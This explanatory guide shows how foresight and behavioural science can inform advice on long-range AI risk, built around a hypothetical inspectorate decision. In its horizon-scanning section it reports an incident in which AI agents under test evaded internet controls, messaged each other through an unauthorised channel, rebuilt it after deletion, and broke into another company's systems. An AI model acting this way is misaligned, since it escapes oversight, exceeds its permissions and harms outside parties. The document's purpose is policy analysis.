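# Foresight and behavioural science applied to long-range AI risks

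## What foresight and behavioural science are, and why they are applied to AI

Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures to inform a decision now. A couple choosing a house do this on a small scale when they ask how it would suit them with a second child, with an ageing parent in the spare room, or on one salary. Behavioural science is the experimental study of how people judge, decide and act, and its use in policy. A canteen manager uses its basic method by moving the fruit next to the till and measuring whether pupils buy more. Governments have used both for years, mostly through separate teams, and some now apply both to artificial intelligence (AI). The hardest application is long-range risk from frontier AI, where an official may have to give advice long before anyone can tell whether it was good. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems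 at a given time, which at present are the models behind the newest chat assistants.

The UK's Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), uses "futures" for systematic thinking about what could happen and "foresight" for the tools for doing it. Many writers treat the two words as near-synonyms.

### A short history

Modern foresight grew out of planning after the Second World War. In the 1950s, researchers at RAND, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from swaying the rest. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, began to call his imagined accounts of the future "scenarios", reportedly borrowing a word that Hollywood studios had just replaced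 with "screenplay".

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recount this history in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* and assess the accuracy of an early Delphi study. The study, from 1964, reported eight specific projections by an expert panel for the year 2000. Seven were wrong, including mining on the Moon, regional control of the weather and a world population of 5.1 billion. Lempert and colleagues had a reason to emphasise such failures, because they were arguing for a newer, computer-based method of their own, but the panel's list is on record.

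In the 1950s the French philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger gave the name *prospective* to a different approach, in which people decide which future is worth having and then work back to what to do about it today. French state planners adopted it in the 1960s. Businesses began using scenarios through the example of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Before the oil crisis of autumn 1973, planners under Pierre Wack had shown Shell's managers scenarios in which the producing countries held back supply and the price rose steeply, so the managers had already considered that situation before it happened. Admirers also credit Shell with responding nimbly to the price collapse of the early 1980s, a success that Lempert and colleagues also cite. Both accounts come largely from people who worked on the scenarios, and nobody can say what the same managers would have done without the scenarios.

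The British government announced its Technology Foresight programme in 1993, which brought scientists, firms and officials together to discuss where technology was heading. Similar exercises spread through Europe and Asia, and several governments, including those of Canada and Singapore, now keep permanent foresight units. Lempert and colleagues argue that such exercises can lay out many futures or recommend a policy but have no way to do both at once, and that participants tend to settle on one or two forecasts when they give advice.

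Modern behavioural science owes most to the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their article *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) described the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that people use to estimate what they do not know, and the errors that result. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant. People make the same error when a seller's high opening price leads them to offer more. Systematic errors of judgement like this are called cognitive biases. In 2010 the British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) in the Cabinet Office to apply such findings to everyday policy. The team tested its ideas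 in randomised trials, for instance by sending different versions of a letter to different groups of taxpayers and comparing how many paid.

### Forecasts, scenarios, plans and deep uncertainty

Suppose a café owner has to decide whether to sign a ten-year lease on a street where the council may build a tram line. A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a defined date, such as "There is a 60% chance that trams will run past the door by the end of 2029." Once the date passes, people can check whether the event happened, and they can score a forecaster over many such statements. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it doesn't need a probability. In one scenario, the trams come, two office blocks fill up, the rent doubles and a chain opens opposite. In another, the roadworks drag on for four years and the line stops short of her street. People normally use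 scenarios in sets, because the owner learns little from one until she compares it with another. A plan is what she intends to do, such as signing for five years with an option to extend. If she mistakes one scenario for a forecast, she may write a plan that works only in that scenario.

Risk and deep uncertainty differ in what people can calculate. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for the part of the unknown that can be calculated, as the probability of a loss times its size. An insurer who knows how many kitchens burn each year faces risk in this sense. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) starts from Knight's definition and ranks other situations by how much an analyst can know. In some, such as choosing a supermarket queue, experience supplies good enough probabilities. In others, such as deciding to keep an umbrella in the car,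 a person needs no probabilities, only a short list of what the weather might do.

Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how the system works. Marchau and colleagues give choosing a profession and choosing whom to marry as everyday examples. Lempert and colleagues, who took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, also include disagreement over how much each outcome is worth. This matters for AI because people who accept the same facts may still disagree about how much innovation to give up for safety.

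A problem that looks like ordinary risk can be more uncertain than it seems. Trains, ferries and airlines were all familiar, but most studies forecasting passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price changes ferry operators would make in response. Marchau and colleagues report that twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still did not carry the traffic planners had expected.

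The remaining terms name tools, or qualities of judgement that the tools should improve. The café can serve for all of them.

| Term | Meaning | At the café |
|---|---|---|
| Critical uncertainty | A factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown | Whether the council builds the tram line |
| Horizon scanning | A systematic search for early evidence of change | Every month the owner reads the council minutes, planning notices and trade press |
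| Weak signal | An early, ambiguous piece of evidence that something may be changing | Two surveyors measure the pavement one morning |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often one is right | Of the deliveries she is "90% sure" will come by eight, nine in ten do |
| Debiasing | A procedure meant to reduce a cognitive bias | She writes down her own valuation before she reads the letting agent's |
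| Policy stress-test | A check of how a policy would perform in each of several scenarios | She works out the accounts for a five-year lease with trams, without trams and with long roadworks |
| Regret | The gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result available there | No trams come; the long lease earns her 20,000 where the short one would have earned 50,000, a regret of 30,000 |
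| Tabletop exercise | A role-play in which participants make decisions as an imagined situation unfolds | The staff spend an evening acting out the week in which roadworks close the street |
| Premortem | An exercise in which a team assumes its plan has failed and explains why | "It is 2030 and we have closed. What happened?" |
| Signpost | An observable indicator, chosen in advance, that shows which way events are going | The council's vote on the tram budget |

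### Why long-range AI risk strains ordinary policy analysis

In ordinary policy analysis, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", analysts list the options, estimate the result of each in every possible future, weight the results by probability and choose the option with the best average. The value of an option *a* is the sum, over all futures *s*, of p(s) × u(a, s), where p(s) is the probability of that future and u(a, s) is the worth of the result. Lempert and colleagues grant that no other basis for a decision is logically consistent when the assumptions behind this method hold.

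The probabilities of long-range AI risks cannot be calculated from past frequencies, because the worst outcomes that people fear, such as a lasting loss of human control over advanced systems, have never happened. Suppose an inspectorate costs 100 million and would certainly prevent an accident that would cost 10 billion. It pays for itself if the accident is more than 1% likely. One adviser puts the chance at 5% and so values the inspectorate at 500 million, while another puts it at 0.1% and values it at 10 million. Both calculate correctly but give opposite advice, and no record exists that would show which estimate is right. Lempert and colleagues expect the parties to such a dispute to pick whatever probabilities suit their side. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can often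 undermine both trust and the decision itself.

Feedback is slow too. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right, but an official who recommends an inspectorate in 2026 might wait until 2036. Even ten years without a disaster would prove little, since a worried adviser may have thought one unlikely in that time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the same difficulty in civil nuclear power, where severe failures are so rare that most people and even most institutions in the industry never experience one. Engineers there could at least study small failures in designs that stayed much the same for years.

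Frontier AI has changed quickly. When the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, the draft contained no rules written for general-purpose models. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the time the Act came into force in August 2024, legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose models. A description of what AI can do today may be out of date before a law based on it passes.

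*Foresight for AGI Safety Strategy*, an informal forum post on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a hypothetical example in which a minister asks for a policy on AI image generation within three months. Officials who had explored the possibility four years earlier would already have a draft, while those starting from nothing would write a poor policy. The post gives no evidence that such drafts get used, and officials may well have prepared for the wrong possibility.

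The standard argument against waiting for clearer evidence is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who set it out in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controls. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, firms have invested, customers have changed their habits, and both will defend what they have.

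Read strictly, Collingridge's dilemma implies that all control of technology is futile, and history refutes that. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites air pollution, aviation and nuclear safety, where industrial democracies did far better than the dilemma would suggest. Some new machines did harm through familiar mechanisms. A novel engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. In nuclear power the mechanisms were harder to predict, but the danger was concentrated in a small number of facilities, which regulators could watch and engineers could fit with several layers of protection. Often control succeeded even though it came late, as when countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. According to the article, late control can succeed only if the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

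Much of the argument over early action on AI depends on whether the harms will be gradual and reversible. If they will be, late control may be good enough, as it was for cars, and acting early risks regulating the wrong thing. But governments will not get a second chance to control harms that are sudden or permanent. *AI's potential futures*, a page from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), bases its case for foresight on this second possibility. It argues that governments should act before some trends become difficult or impossible to reverse, but offers little evidence that such trends exist.

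Frontier AI does not obviously resemble the success stories either. The law review article finds control hardest where the cause of harm is newly identified, where much depends on how people and politicians respond, and where the technology is diffuse and loosely defined. Frontier AI fits all three descriptions fairly well. It looks more like nuclear power in one respect, because a few companies in a small number of countries dominate its development, as the OECD notes. Inspectors would therefore know which companies to visit, though for most countries those companies are abroad.

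Collingridge also recommended ways to deal with the dilemma, although Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite him discuss only the dilemma itself. He favoured decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, several technical options kept open at once, and systems of many small units rather than a few huge ones. On this view, an official who cannot know which policy is right can still ask which would do the least harm if it proved wrong.

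### What each discipline lends the other

Foresight has many procedures for thinking about the future, but comparatively little evidence that they work. These procedures all rely on human judgement, and Lempert and colleagues summarise psychological research showing that people see welcome trends in data that contain none, are overconfident about how events will unfold, and hold beliefs that violate the basic laws of probability. Experts also consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Specialists in a workshop may cancel out each other's biases, but they may just as easily share the same one. Behavioural science can test whether the procedures work. For example, an experimenter can randomly assign officials to read either a set of scenarios or a single forecast, then compare how wide a range of outcomes each group allows for.

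The second contribution is to the content of the futures. The danger from an AI system will depend partly on whether its users trust it too much, whether staff report their concerns and whether firms obey rules that cost them money. The OECD's *Behavioural science* page lists overreliance on AI and the erosion of critical thinking among the effects that governments should study. It also describes a toolkit that the UK Cabinet Office created to find hidden risks in the routine use of AI. The toolkit was applied to 6,000 government staff who used tools such as ChatGPT, and it helped to identify biased messaging and a feeling among staff that the tools were replacing them. These findings concern today's office software, and nobody knows how well they will apply to much more capable systems.

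Behavioural science cannot directly test how people will behave in 2040, because its experiments put present-day people in situations that already exist or that a researcher can stage. Foresight can suggest situations worth staging, such as one in which an inspector gets most of the evidence from the AI system under inspection, or one in which a minister has a day to decide whether to halt a model's release.

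### The example: a body to inspect frontier AI developers

Suppose a mid-sized country has good universities and some AI start-ups but no frontier AI developer. Its hospitals, banks and ministries increasingly depend on AI systems built abroad. The government asks an official whether it should set up a body to inspect frontier developers, with powers to test their models and read their safety records, and if so, when.

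An inspectorate founded this year may hire scarce specialists to look for the wrong things, and foreign developers may ignore it or keep their products out of a market that size. If the country waits eight years, the inspectorate may face companies that the country can no longer do without. As a middle course, Parliament could pass the law now but let the powers take effect only when certain signposts appear, or the government could buy a share in an inspectorate run jointly with neighbouring countries.

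Her work falls into nine steps:

1. Choose a question that the government can act on, and scan for early signs of change.
2. Ask experts what they expect, in a way that brings out their disagreements and lets someone score their forecasts later.
3. Build a set of scenarios around the critical uncertainties, as the UK government has done for AI.
4. Check what the scenarios do to the judgement of the people who read them.
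5. Work out how developers, inspectors, users and the public would probably behave in each future.
6. Stress-test the possible inspectorates, including the option of having none, and compare their regret.
7. Look for the weak points of the favoured plan with colleagues, by premortem and tabletop exercise.
8. Put the advice to ministers in a form that gets a decision, although the danger is distant and the costs fall now.
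9. Go back years later and compare the forecasts, scenarios and signposts with what happened.

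## Choosing the question and scanning for early signs

The official in the mid-sized country may start with only a note from the minister's office: "The minister is worried about AI. What should we be doing?" Before collecting evidence, she has to turn that worry into a scoping question, which every later exercise will help to answer.

### From a worry to a question

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for officials who do foresight work, begins with three choices. The first is how broad the subject should be. A team that studies the future of the car will probably miss changes in how people travel, and might do better to study transport or mobility. The second is the timeframe, which should run past the next election to 10 or 20 years or more. The third is whether the team covers the whole subject or supplies one input to a larger piece of work.

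A team can settle the breadth, timeframe and extent of its question and still produce something that no minister can use. "The future of AI oversight to 2040" has all three, but it isn't tied to a decision. The official therefore also writes down the decision, its owner (the person who will take it), the deadline, and a boundary.

A poor version of her question would be "How do we keep the country safe from AI?" It covers faked videos, lost jobs, military drones and the loss of human control over advanced systems, and no single minister is responsible for all of them. Her team could work on it for years without knowing whether they had finished.

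A better version is: "Should the digital minister ask Parliament, by June 2027, for a body to inspect the developers of frontier AI used in this country, and if so, when should its powers begin, given how frontier AI might develop up to 2040?" The minister makes the decision and has a deadline. The second date sets how far ahead the team looks. The question leaves out military systems and the rules for chatbots in schools, which other people can deal with. The answer can also be no, whereas asking "How should we set up an AI inspectorate?" would assume that the minister had already decided to create one.

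GO-Science advises teams to define the scope quite widely, because such projects are meant to look beyond current issues. A team can follow this advice even when the decision it is informing is narrow, as long as it looks widely for evidence. A shortage of engineers or a change in insurance law could matter to an inspectorate as much as a new AI model.

If she doesn't know what the minister is worried about, she can interview the minister and others first. GO-Science recommends seven open questions that Shell pioneered for its scenario work. In one, interviewees say what they would ask a time traveller who knows how things turned out. A minister who would ask "Did the foreign companies ever let us in?" is worried about compliance, so the scoping question should leave room for it. Interviews take about an hour, the interviewer avoids prompting, and quotations are anonymous. In GO-Science's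 experience, the first 12 to 15 interviews inside an organisation bring out most of the strategic issues.

### Choosing sources and recording signals

Once the question is settled, horizon scanning can begin. GO-Science suggests starting with no more than ten scanners from a range of backgrounds, with two or three people to organise them. The scanners can work for several weeks or continuously, and scanning can be a small part of their ordinary jobs.

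The scanners first agree on where to look. The quickest source is other people's published scans, although these are always somewhat out of date. GO-Science also lists professional journals, newspapers from around the world, researchers' blogs, interviews, and web searches that combine the subject with a distant year such as "2040". For sources in other languages, it suggests following foreign scientists on social media, since many summarise their work in English. For the inspectorate, the official might add developers' safety reports, court filings and insurers' notices of what they will no longer cover.

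Each scanner then writes roughly one page a week on what they found, how it relates to the scoping question and why it might matter. Scanners should read the original document instead of someone's account of it, and include things that seem irrelevant at first. Ten scanners produce about 60 pages in six weeks. The organisers sort these into political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes, and count the pages in each category. If 45 of the 60 are technological, the team has been neglecting the other categories.

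A form published with the toolkit, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), has spaces for the signal, the date, a description, the sources, and scores from 1 to 5 for the scale of the impact and the certainty of the outcome. The official adds spaces for the assumption the event challenges, what it would mean if the event happened again, and what would confirm or weaken her reading of it.

### A signal record: the Hugging Face incident

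In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than the company applies to its public products. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left each other messages through an unauthorised channel, and searched other companies' computers for solutions to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity.

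Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI had earlier evidence. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May a team noticed an agent using the message channel and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. When a security team repaired the damaged system in early July, its leaders did not know about the message channel or see why it mattered. The team accidentally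 wiped the channel, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July.

The note of 12 May was a weak signal in the strict sense, because it was early and ambiguous. A ministry relying on newspapers would not have learned of it before July. By late August, when the official fills in her record, the incident is no longer a weak signal, but its implications for the years ahead are still unclear.

| Entry | The official's record |
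|---|---|
| Scoping question | Should the minister seek an inspectorate by June 2027, and when should its powers begin? |
| Signal | AI agents under test broke into another company's systems |
| Submitted | 27 August 2026, digital ministry |
| Scale of impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Certainty of outcome | 2 out of 5: the break-in is well documented, but nobody knows how common such behaviour will become |
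| Time horizon and category | Next five years; technological and legal |
| What people observed | The agents evaded their controls, cooperated without permission and entered outside systems. Staff had seen earlier signs and let testing continue |
| Assumption it challenges | Developers can contain a model while they test it, so outsiders face danger only after its release |
| If it happened again | An inspectorate with powers only over released products would come too late. A country with no developer of its own could suffer harm from a test abroad |
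| What would confirm this reading | Outside researchers reproduce the behaviour; it occurs at several developers, and in tests that have nothing to do with hacking |
| What would weaken it | Researchers trace it to one flawed training run or to unusual test conditions, and it stops when developers correct them |
| Sources | OpenAI; Axios |

Some evidence for the confirming entry had already appeared. Axios reports that in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

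Part of OpenAI's explanation belongs in the weakening entry. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. It is unusual for agents that rarely give up to be working with reduced safeguards on tasks they may be unable to solve. But OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more frequent during an earlier training run, which suggests that the behaviour did not begin with this test.

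Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in a total of six days on the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and wants outsiders to have much more access after incidents like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what that would involve: running the models to try to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar cases. Researchers could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Until somebody does this, the official has good reason to leave the certainty score at 2.

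### Clustering, ranking and passing the result on

After six weeks, the team needs to find what its records have in common. In GO-Science's view, grouping them by themes that emerge from the records is often more interesting than using the six standard categories. The standard categories would put the Hugging Face record under technology, next to news about computer chips. A theme could connect it to other kinds of records. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident, and another scanner might have found an insurer that excludes damage done by AI agents. All three records concern who pays when a test harms a bystander, a theme none of the scanners set out to look for.

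The team then ranks the themes, usually in a half-day workshop. GO-Science offers two charts for this. The first plots impact against likelihood, and it works badly for long-range AI risk. An adviser who puts the chance of a serious accident at 5% would place the same theme in a different box from one who puts it at 0.1%. The chart also labels high-impact, low-likelihood events "medium to low risks", although GO-Science tells teams to include some of them in the report.

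The second chart plots importance against how certain the outcome is, so participants can agree that an outcome is uncertain without agreeing on its probability. The inspectorate's chart might look like this, with GO-Science's recommended action in each box.

| | Outcome fairly certain | Outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More important | Act now: hospitals and banks will depend more on foreign AI | Use in scenarios: whether developers can contain the models they test |
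| Less important | Set aside: ministries will keep revising their guidance on chatbots | Keep watching: whether developers adopt a common format for safety reports |

The themes in the top right-hand box are the critical uncertainties, which the official will later use to build her scenarios. GO-Science suggests taking four to eight themes into the final report and asking of each whether the organisation already understands it and whether current policy already allows for it. The minister learns nothing new from a theme that every colleague knows about, even if it is important.

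The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) has a working system for passing on scanning results. Its *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) describes scanners around the world who recorded signals every day. Every fortnight the team wrote up the six most novel signals and labelled each one as information only, an opportunity or risk, or a subject for research. Readers could tell from the label whether they needed to act. Every six months the team grouped the signals into trends and chose six relevant to the department's priorities.

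Both filters can exclude useful signals. A team that selects for novelty tends to drop repeat sightings of the same thing, but it would need those to show that the Hugging Face incident is part of a pattern. A team that selects for relevance to current priorities can miss issues that no policy team covers yet. Defra reports that 556 staff engaged with the material and that policy teams used it in their analysis, but it names no decision that changed as a result. The design firm that did the scanning also wrote the account.

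OpenAI's staff failed to pass on what they had seen. People had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July repair did not know what those messages meant. A label such as "risk: tell whoever can stop the test" might have helped, though that is easy to say in hindsight, because the same staff presumably saw many oddities that came to nothing. GO-Science recommends involving decision-makers throughout instead of handing them a report at the end, so that somebody with authority has at least heard of the signal before it becomes urgent.

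### Errors of attention

Scanners can only record what they notice, and people notice selectively. *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making* defines availability bias as judging how frequent, important or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, examples of AI hacking will come easily to the official's scanners. They may fill the file with these examples and overlook a slower change, such as experienced safety inspectors leaving public service for better-paid jobs.

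Confirmation bias is the tendency to select, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. A scanner who favours an inspectorate reads the incident as proof that developers cannot police themselves, while a colleague who opposes one notes that OpenAI investigated it, published its findings and let outsiders in. Both rely on true facts. In the entry for what would weaken their reading, each has to write down what would change their mind before the next piece of news arrives.

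Relying on familiar sources narrows a scan from the start. Officials tend to read what their department subscribes to, in their own language. *How merging creative design and futures at Defra* (2025) explains that Defra's scanners deliberately looked at subcultures, art and design, and took on extra people for places where information was hard to get. Newspapers also skew a scan. *Making better decisions in groups* summarises the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that pundits who consider many hypotheses generally predict better than those who consider few, while the media prefer to hear from those who consider few. A team that gets its experts' views from the headlines will therefore hear too much from the less accurate ones.

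Like-minded colleagues make all of this worse. If the most senior person on the team calls the incident "a cybersecurity story", others may stop sending in records about its legal side, and people reading the file could soon conclude that the incident had no legal side.

In *Seeing the Future Through Colored Glasses*, Faiella, Coletto and Corazza (2025) collected 25 heuristics and biases that affect thinking about the future and sorted them into three groups. The nine in "Cherry Picking" affect which information people collect and use. The eight in "Group Bubble" arise when people work together. The eight in "Outcome Misperception" draw attention towards the future people want and away from other possible futures. The grouping is useful to the official because each kind of error affects a different stage of the work. Cherry Picking affects scanners' choice of sources, Group Bubble affects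 the workshop, and Outcome Misperception affects the summary written for a minister with a favourite option.

Faiella and colleagues explore changes to foresight methods as remedies, and argue that people who are aware of these errors could uncover possibilities they would otherwise neglect. These remedies are proposals, as are those in *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes* (Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke, 2020). Schirrmeister and colleagues set out when each bias is likely to occur and how to modify a scenario exercise to reduce it or make use of it, and they want facilitators who know the psychology. GO-Science's advice to mix backgrounds, count records by category and read originals is sensible, but it rests on practitioners' experience. Defra's figures show how many people used its wider scan, not whether the scanners caught more.

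The shortage of tests extends beyond foresight. In a review of ways to reduce bias in organisations, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti observe that management researchers have established the harm that biases do but paid less attention to remedies. Faiella and Corazza (2025), in *Cognitive mechanisms in foresight*, call on psychologists and foresight practitioners to work together on open questions. For now, the official should treat these precautions as plausible and easy to take, without assuming that a team that has followed them is free of bias.

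### How widely to scan

A team that scans more widely misses fewer important items but collects more false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 articles and reports appear in a month and that 20 of them matter for the inspectorate. With loose criteria, the scanners keep 1,000 items and catch 18 of the 20. With strict criteria, they keep 40 and catch 10.

| | Loose criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
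| Items kept for reading | 1,000 | 40 |
| Important items caught | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | 982 | 30 |
| Important items missed | 2 | 10 |
| Share of kept items that matter | 1.8% | 25% |
| Reading time at six minutes each | 100 hours | 4 hours |

The strict criteria look far more efficient, since one item in four turns out to be useful. The loose criteria catch eight more important items but take 96 more hours of reading, or 12 hours for each extra item. Those hours were worth spending if one of the eight was the first report of agents escaping from a test, but not if all eight would have reached the newspapers within a week anyway.

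Software can reduce the reading needed to find each useful article. At the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, analysts used to read up to 800 articles a month, of which about 1% proved useful. Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* describes the system the laboratory built instead. It sorts more than 300,000 articles a month by topic, picks out papers with few links to other work, filters by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and then has a language model assess what remains. As many as 40% of the articles analysts read are now useful.

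This is a before-and-after measurement, which the remedies for bias lack, but it covers only wasted reading, and the laboratory gives no figure for what the system misses. A list of key phrases also reflects what analysts already thought worth looking for, although the search for weakly linked papers may compensate for some of that.

Misses are hard to count because nobody sees them. With the strict criteria in the example, the 9,960 rejected items include 10 important ones, so a team that checked 1,000 rejects at random would expect to find one. The team could also check old scans, since people now know which developments became important. Planting known signals takes less work. The official could take a month of articles from several years ago, make sure it contains ten early reports of things that later mattered, and count how many of the ten her scanners pick out. If she gave the same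 articles to two teams and had only one follow a remedy for bias, she would also learn whether the remedy worked.

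## Asking experts: Delphi, surveys and forecasting tournaments

The official's scan left her with a critical uncertainty, which is whether developers can contain the models they test. No document will resolve it, but she can ask people who know the field. Her two advisers disagree, with one putting the chance of a serious accident at 5% and the other at 0.1%. Asking a larger group would show her whether either view is unusual, as long as her questions don't push people towards an answer and somebody can check later who was right.

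The question "Can developers contain their models?" is too vague to check. Two experts could expect the same events and still answer differently, because one calls a brief escape a failure and the other doesn't. A better question would be "By 31 December 2030, will an AI system under test do at least $10 million of damage to an organisation other than its developer, according to a court or a government report?" Experts can answer with a probability, and anyone can look up the result in January 2031.

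### Three ways of asking

GO-Science's version of Delphi starts with an open question to 12 to 16 people from different sectors and disciplines. In the first round, each person names about ten issues that could matter. The organisers group similar answers, so that 140 suggestions might become 50 issues, and send the list back. In the second round, each person picks the ten most important, and the organisers keep roughly the 40% with the most votes, which is 20 issues in this example. In the third round, the panel scores these out of ten for importance and perhaps for urgency. The exercise takes three to six months, and the organisers have to chase people who stop replying. The UK's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to a larger Delphi on the food system over the next ten years, and used the result to focus its research for the next two years.

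This procedure produces a list of priorities. To get probabilities, the official would ask each panellist for a number and a reason, show everyone the answers without names, and let them revise. Panellists who misread the question can then correct themselves, and those who know something the others don't can explain it. Some may move their numbers towards the middle only because they dislike being the odd one out, so she should ask anyone who changes a number to say why.

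*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi with 272 AI experts in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% if governments and companies took no extra precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%, or 12% with cost-effective precautions.

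Those figures are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as privacy. Saeri and colleagues add that the percentages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts also held developers of general-purpose AI and public bodies, including regulators, most responsible for dealing with the risks. That gives the official some support for inspection, though not for inspection by a mid-sized country acting alone.

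A one-off survey is quicker and can reach thousands of people. The organisers define the group they want to hear from, send out the questions once, and report how many people replied and how far they disagreed. In 2023 the OECD asked its expert group on AI futures to rate 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions). Members scored each from 0 to 10 for importance, and again for how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. The OECD also measured how widely the scores varied. A minister would want to know whether an item averaged 6 because everybody found it fairly important or because half the group gave it 10 and the other half 2. Some members objected that the survey asked little about the speed of change, and that people had given high scores to what they already understood. Others suggested asking everyone again later to see who had changed their mind, which would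 have made the survey more like a Delphi.

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions with exact dates and rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters give probabilities and can usually update them as news arrives. When the date passes, the organisers score each forecast against what happened and often pay prizes. Tournaments are the only one of the three methods with a built-in check against events. However, they work only for questions that get a clear answer while the result is still useful.

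| Method | Suits | Possible use for the inspectorate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | People from different fields who can learn from each other's reasons | Which failures should inspectors look for? | Three to six months |
| One-off survey | The opinions of a large group, and how they change if the survey is repeated | When do AI researchers expect AI to match human workers? | Weeks |
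| Forecasting tournament | Events that will or won't happen by a known date | Will a test do $10 million of damage by the end of 2030? | Weeks for the forecasts; until 2031 for the scores |

### The Brier score

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, the organisers write the forecast as a number from 0 to 1, record the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. A forecaster's score is the average over all the questions:

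Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a bold adviser and a cautious adviser each forecast four events for the coming year.

| Event | Happened? | Bold adviser | Squared error | Cautious adviser | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring country passes an inspection law | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
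| A developer withdraws a product from the region | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A developer admits foreign inspectors | No | 70% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| A court fines a developer over a failed test | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.14 | | 0.18 |

The bold adviser does better overall despite one bad miss. If she had been 99% sure about the foreign inspectors, that miss alone would have given her a penalty of 0.98, and she would have lost.

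Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, her expected score is 0.30, and if she hedges and reports 50%, it is 0.25.

The score is of little use for rare events, though. Suppose the advisers' 5% and 0.1% were forecasts of a serious accident by 2036. If none happens, they score 0.0025 and 0.000001, which are almost the same. If one happens, they score 0.90 and 0.998, which are both very poor. The official can't judge whom to trust from a single forecast like this, so she needs scores on many questions, including some whose answers are hard to guess.

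### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 11.6% and their median, the middle answer, is 5%. A third way to combine their answers is to pool the odds. An event's odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 40% becomes 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.060, which converts back to a probability of about 5.7%.

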